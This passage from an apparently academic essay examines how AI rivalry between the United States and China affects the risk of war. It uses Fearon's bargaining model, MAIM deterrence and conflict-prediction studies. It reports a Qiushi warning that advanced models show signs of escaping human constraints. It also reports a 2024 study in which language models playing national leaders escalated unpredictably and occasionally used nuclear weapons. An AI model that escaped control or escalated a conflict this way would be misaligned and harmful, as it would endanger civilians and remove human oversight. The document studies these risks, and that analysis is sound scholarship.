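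Japan and South Korea are American allies, but He and Heeks find them reluctant to fully support export controls against China. American and Chinese researchers also continued to work together as the rivalry grew. The Mail & Guardian's *AI, global dynamics and the implications for Africa* (2023), by unnamed members of a University of Johannesburg research unit, reports 9,660 joint American and Chinese AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. American researchers wrote only 3,560 with British colleagues. A realist could answer that governments tolerated this work while they thought the stakes were low. He and Heeks note that research security rules in both countries have since made it harder.

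Scholars can accept all of this and still use the security dilemma. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton defends realism as a useful starting point for studying AI and lists the security dilemma among the concepts worth keeping. Bode's criticism applies when scholars treat it as the whole explanation.

### Machines that might act for themselves

Arsenault argues that the realism chapter neglects machine agency, the possibility that AI systems might one day act independently enough to count as actors. If they did, structural realists could no longer assume that states are the main actors, and classical realists could no longer trace all conflict to human nature. She accepted in 2023 that AI had no such agency yet, and praised Ndzendze and Marwala for not treating machines as people. They ask in an earlier chapter whether AI is only a tool or a separate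 level of analysis, but they do not bring the question into their discussion of power.

The question has since reached official politics. An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an explosion of machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay did not set policy, and China has kept developing its models. But it expressed fear of the technology itself, whereas the 2017 plan was concerned with falling behind other countries.

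A shared fear of this kind can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt, in which a state does best to show restraint if its rival does and to arm if its rival arms. Suppose that if either state arms, each suffers an expected loss of 3, because a system that escaped control would harm everyone. The payoff for mutual restraint stays at 3, but the payoff for arming alone falls from 5 to 2, for restraint alone from 0 to −3, and for mutual arming from 1 to −2. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more likely than not to show restraint.

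The result depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. If one estimates the expected loss at less than 2, it will still prefer to arm alone, and the other will have to arm in response. A Chinese warning about loss of control therefore does little to encourage restraint unless Washington shares the concern and believes Beijing is sincere.

### Parity as a route to agreement

African Futures and Innovation argues that the narrowing gap between the two countries is good news, though hegemonic stability theorists would expect it to make war more likely. The article puts the American lead at about seven months and treats this as near parity. It suggests that parity is probably a precondition for governing AI, because a country far ahead has little reason to accept limits and one far behind will suspect a trap.

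The argument relies on the history of nuclear weapons, which supports it only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972, when their arsenals had become roughly comparable. But governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of the article's main examples of successful oversight, in 1957, when the United States was far ahead. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the two signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. A frightening crisis seems to have mattered at least as much as comparable arsenals, and the article concedes that effective rules for AI may come only after a disaster.

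Parity in AI may also be less stable than nuclear parity. Building a nuclear arsenal takes years and requires large facilities that satellites can see, so both superpowers could expect a rough balance to last long enough to negotiate. In AI, a seven-month lead could double or disappear with the next generation of models, and a government that expects to be ahead next year has a reason to postpone talks.

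## Whether AI makes war more or less likely

Ndzendze and Marwala have changed their view of whether AI makes war more likely. In 2018 Ndzendze was hopeful because he expected AI to help states see how strong their rivals were and to give them more reasons to trade. In their 2023 book, he and Marwala compare information warfare to nuclear deterrence and expect automation to weaken trade. Marwala has since warned that AI could make a crisis move too fast for diplomats.

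### Bluffing and bargaining

Ndzendze's 2018 article is about the information problem. States keep their strength secret, so their rivals have to estimate it, and an overconfident state may start a war it then loses. He argues that AI could calculate a rival's capabilities and readiness so precisely that wars begun by bluffing would become rare and might disappear.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops two rational states from reaching a settlement instead of going to war. War is costly, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each of them what it expects to gain by fighting, without the costs.

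Suppose A and B are arguing over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. A puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, so it expects 70 − 5 = 65 from a war and will not accept less. B puts A's chance at 50 per cent, so B expects 50 − 5 = 45 from a war and will concede at most 55. No division satisfies both. If both accept that A's chance is 60 per cent, A will settle for 55 and B will concede up to 65. Any split that gives A between 55 and 65 is then better for both than war.

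This supports Ndzendze, and AI would not have to be very precise. The two states would together lose 10 by fighting, so they can disagree by up to 10 percentage points and still find a settlement.

But Fearon gives three reasons why their estimates might differ. Emotion may bias a state's leaders, for example if they believe nationalist claims that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or one state may know things that the other does not. Ndzendze's argument relies mainly on machines' computing power, which helps with complexity but cannot by itself supply facts that a rival has hidden. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence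 about Russian forces and knew more about their own army's recent reforms. Fearon argues that states in this position often keep quiet because revealing an advantage helps the enemy prepare for it.

A state's willingness to fight is even harder to calculate. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government took little notice, because it expected Russia to issue such a warning whether or not it meant to fight.

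Ndzendze's own examples support different conclusions. He credits Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme with showing the Soviet Union how far behind it was. But the United States never built the missile shield that Reagan described, so if the programme did intimidate Soviet leaders, it did so partly by exaggeration. His better example is European integration, which began by linking the French and German war industries so that each country would notice if the other started to rearm. That worked because both governments agreed to be open, and more capable AI cannot make governments do that.

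### When knowing more leads to war

Even with perfect information, states would still face what Fearon calls commitment problems, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war now keeps it for both. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 120 − 5 = 115 from fighting now. Both states know that B will have a far better AI next year, which will reduce A's chance of winning to zero. B will then concede at most 5, its cost of fighting. Even if B hands over the whole 100 this year, A can expect at most 105 in total, so it fights. Both would be better off if B gave A 100 this year and 20 next year, but nobody can make B keep that promise.

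A slower change would be less dangerous. If A expected to have a 50 per cent chance next year, B would concede up to 55 then, and A would need only 60 this year to prefer peace.

In the first case A attacks because it knows about B's coming AI, and without that knowledge it would have settled. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its author thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, and no other country could then hold it to a treaty. The author favours more openness about AI capabilities but concedes that it could backfire by showing a country how much it has to fear.

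AI also adds to the information problem. According to the post, satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Arsenault raised the same difficulty about counting software, and it grows when companies keep their best models for internal use.

### Does parity keep the peace?

Marwala used AI to predict conflict long before he wrote about how AI affects war. In *Militarized Conflict Modeling Using Computational Intelligence* (2011), he and the political scientist Monica Lagazio trained neural networks and several other kinds of model to estimate the risk of a militarised dispute between two countries, a category that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They then varied the inputs to see which mattered most, and proposed using the models to find changes that would preserve peace. One chapter, *Neuro-rough sets for modeling interstate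 conflict*, combined a neural network with a method that produces readable rules, and reported that the hybrid kept the network's accuracy.

An earlier study shows more clearly how well such models work. In *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, Habtemariam, Lagazio and Marwala (2007) used data from 1946 to 1992, in which each case was one pair of countries in one year. They described each pair by seven variables: alliance, shared border, distance, major-power status, relative capability, democracy and trade. They trained their models on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases, then tested them on 26,737 other cases, of which 392 were disputes.

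Their most accurate model, a support vector machine, correctly identified 75 per cent of the disputes and 79 per cent of the peaceful cases. Because disputes are rare, these rates produce about 294 correct warnings and 5,500 false ones. A government that mobilised at every warning would be wrong about 19 times out of 20, and would alarm its neighbours each time.

In chapter 6 of the 2023 book, Ndzendze and Marwala report that in the 2011 model, two equally militarised states are less likely to fight if both know they are equal, because neither expects to win. In the 2007 study, by contrast, Habtemariam and colleagues' neural network predicted 98 per cent fewer disputes when they set the capability ratio to its maximum, making one state in every pair far stronger. The figure is only a rough indication, since in reality not every pair could be so unequal, and the support vector machine gave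 inconsistent results in the same exercise. But the 2007 models could not have tested whether *known* parity makes states less likely to fight, because none of the seven variables records what governments know about each other.

Other evidence counts against the claim that parity makes war less likely. Douglas Lemke found that war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America is associated with parity and with dissatisfaction with the status quo, though the strength of the link varies by region. Two pages after their claim about parity, Ndzendze and Marwala also predict, in line with hegemonic stability theory, that war becomes more likely as a rival closes the gap with the leading state. A closing gap leads to parity, so the two claims seem to contradict each other.

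Fearon's model can reconcile them. If both states put A's chance at 50 per cent, any split that gives A between 45 and 55 avoids war. If both put it at 90 per cent, the range is 85 to 95. The two ranges are equally wide, so known parity is no safer than known superiority. The risk of war depends on whether the existing division matches the balance of power. Suppose A holds 90 of the 100 because it used to be much stronger, and B has since caught up. B has 10 and expects 45 from a war, so it will fight unless A gives up at least 35. A should prefer that to fighting, but only if it accepts that it has lost its lead.

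A closing gap can therefore be dangerous while the stronger state denies the change or fears that it will continue, but the two states can live in peace at parity once both have recognised it and adjusted. This also fits Lemke's finding about dissatisfaction. To reconcile the two ideas this way, however, Ndzendze and Marwala would have to add dissatisfaction and the speed of change to their hypothesis, which now covers only the gap.

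### Information warfare and nuclear deterrence

Under mutually assured destruction, neither side attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. Ndzendze and Marwala argue in chapter 4 that AI-driven information warfare (attacks on an opponent's data, communications or beliefs) would work similarly. They point out that nuclear and information attacks can both hit civilian as well as military targets, and that writers on information warfare have borrowed the nuclear term "first strike".

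The passage they quote, from a 2003 article by Matt Bishop and Emily Goldman, undermines the comparison. It describes a strong temptation to disrupt an enemy's systems before a war or crisis begins, and mutually assured destruction is supposed to remove that temptation.

Nuclear deterrence works because some weapons, such as missiles on submarines, would survive a first strike. Ndzendze and Marwala write that an information attack may aim to ruin a rival's communications so completely that it cannot launch a second strike. If the attack fails, the victim can retaliate with missiles or troops, but then the older weapons provide the deterrence.

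Retaliation also requires knowing whom to hit. Radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site within minutes, whereas identifying a hacker can take months. In February 2022, just before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled satellite modems used by the country's armed forces, among others. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May. Ukraine had little need for that confirmation because Russia had already invaded, but without an invasion, those months of doubt would have made a threat to retaliate much less convincing. The attack also fell far short of destruction, since Ukraine kept fighting.

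Finally, a deterrent has to be visible. Nuclear powers can test and parade their missiles without making them useless, but a state that reveals a flaw it has found in a rival's software gives the rival a chance to fix it.

The advantage of striking first can prevent a settlement. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 50 per cent chance if B does. A will again demand 65 and B will again concede at most 55, even though they now agree on every figure.

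### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt (who chaired the American AI commission) and Wang (2025) also borrow from nuclear deterrence, but they want to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that aggressively sought sole control of the most advanced AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

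Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish a rival after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop the rival before it has attacked anyone. MAIM is a response to the commitment problem because A prevents B from gaining the advantage instead of trusting B's promises about next year. Sabotage may also do less damage than a war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would have to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence to know when to act, which is harder than the proposal suggests. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival.

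*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could escalate into military conflict. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. But the paper also argues that deterrence has one advantage over an open race, which is that it would slow both sides down.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They expect threats of sabotage in any case, and think that stabilising measures could turn these threats into a system of deterrence. MIRI accepts that states are unlikely to do nothing. The reply is persuasive as a forecast, but it does not show that the threats would keep the peace. If one state can't tell whether its rival is close to superintelligence, it may sabotage the rival too early,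 and the rival may treat this as the start of a war.

### Trade and the cost of war

Trade leaves more room for a settlement by raising the cost of war. In the first example, a war would cost each state 5, so they could disagree by up to 10 points about A's chances and still settle. If lost trade raised the cost to 15 each, they could disagree by up to 30 points. If the cost fell to 2 each, a disagreement of more than 4 points would rule out a settlement.

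In 2018 Ndzendze expected commerce to prevail over militarism. He argued that no country can build a computer alone, because the industry needs open sea routes and foreign materials, markets and cheap labour. He also cited a figure attributing 38.6 per cent of new patents in 2016 to people filing outside their country of citizenship.

The 2023 book, which develops a model from the 2021 one, reaches the opposite conclusion. If robots at home can replace cheap labour abroad, companies have less need for long international supply chains, and states have less to lose by fighting. Ndzendze and Marwala expect this of countries that automation leaves behind, so their argument applies better to poorer countries that lose their place in manufacturing than to the United States and China. They also ask whether governments will still need to consult their citizens about war once machines do most of the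 fighting. If not, leaders will risk less politically by going to war.

Ndzendze and Marwala offer the trade argument as a hypothesis, and there is little evidence for it. In the 2007 study, the neural network predicted only 6 per cent fewer disputes when trade was raised to its maximum. If that is right, losing trade might not make disputes much more likely, but the figure is uncertain because the study's two techniques ranked the variables differently. Automation also had not visibly reduced trade by 2024, when the UN's trade body put world trade at a record of about $33 trillion.

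AI has also created new dependence of the kind Ndzendze described in 2018. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines. But the United States has used that dependence to restrict China's access to this technology, which gives China a reason to become self-sufficient. China would then have less to lose from a conflict.

Losing trade could also worsen the information problem. Ndzendze and Marwala cite Erik Gartzke and colleagues, who argue that economic ties give states a costly way to show resolve without using force. A government that gives up a valuable export market proves that it cares about a dispute, while one with no trade to sacrifice may have to move troops instead.

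### Crises at machine speed

In recent articles, Marwala is much less optimistic about prediction than Ndzendze was in 2018. In *From Black Box to Watchtower* (United Nations University, 2026), he writes that eliminating uncertainty is impossible and that opaque forecasts can increase the risk of miscalculation. He wants models that show where their evidence is weak, so that officials can challenge them.

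He is also concerned about speed. In *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, 2026), he warns of "flash wars", in which rival AI systems react to each other before people can intervene. For example, state A's system might put the chance of an attack by state B at 70 per cent and place A's forces on alert. B's system might then detect the alert and mobilise B's forces, which A's system would treat as confirmation of its prediction.

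The mistake is to treat B's reaction as independent evidence. Suppose B would mobilise in 90 per cent of cases if it were planning an attack, and in 80 per cent if it were only responding to A's alert. B's mobilisation should then raise A's estimate from 70 to about 72 per cent. But if A's system leaves out the effect of A's alert and puts the chance that a peaceful B would mobilise at 10 per cent, the estimate rises to about 95 per cent. Officials might notice the error if they had a few hours, but they would have no chance to if the system responded in milliseconds.

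Marwala recommends "deliberate friction", including human control over decisions that could escalate a conflict and limits on how quickly models can retrain without human oversight. Financial markets offer some support for this. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. States have no equivalent body that can pause both sides' systems. Marwala notes that a delay of three seconds can be critical against a hypersonic missile, so a government may be unwilling to slow its own systems unless it trusts its rival to do the same.

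The evidence that AI would escalate a real crisis is still limited. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the simulation had no human officials who could overrule them. Nobody has documented a war that began with algorithms reacting to each other. Even so, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they announced no way to verify compliance.
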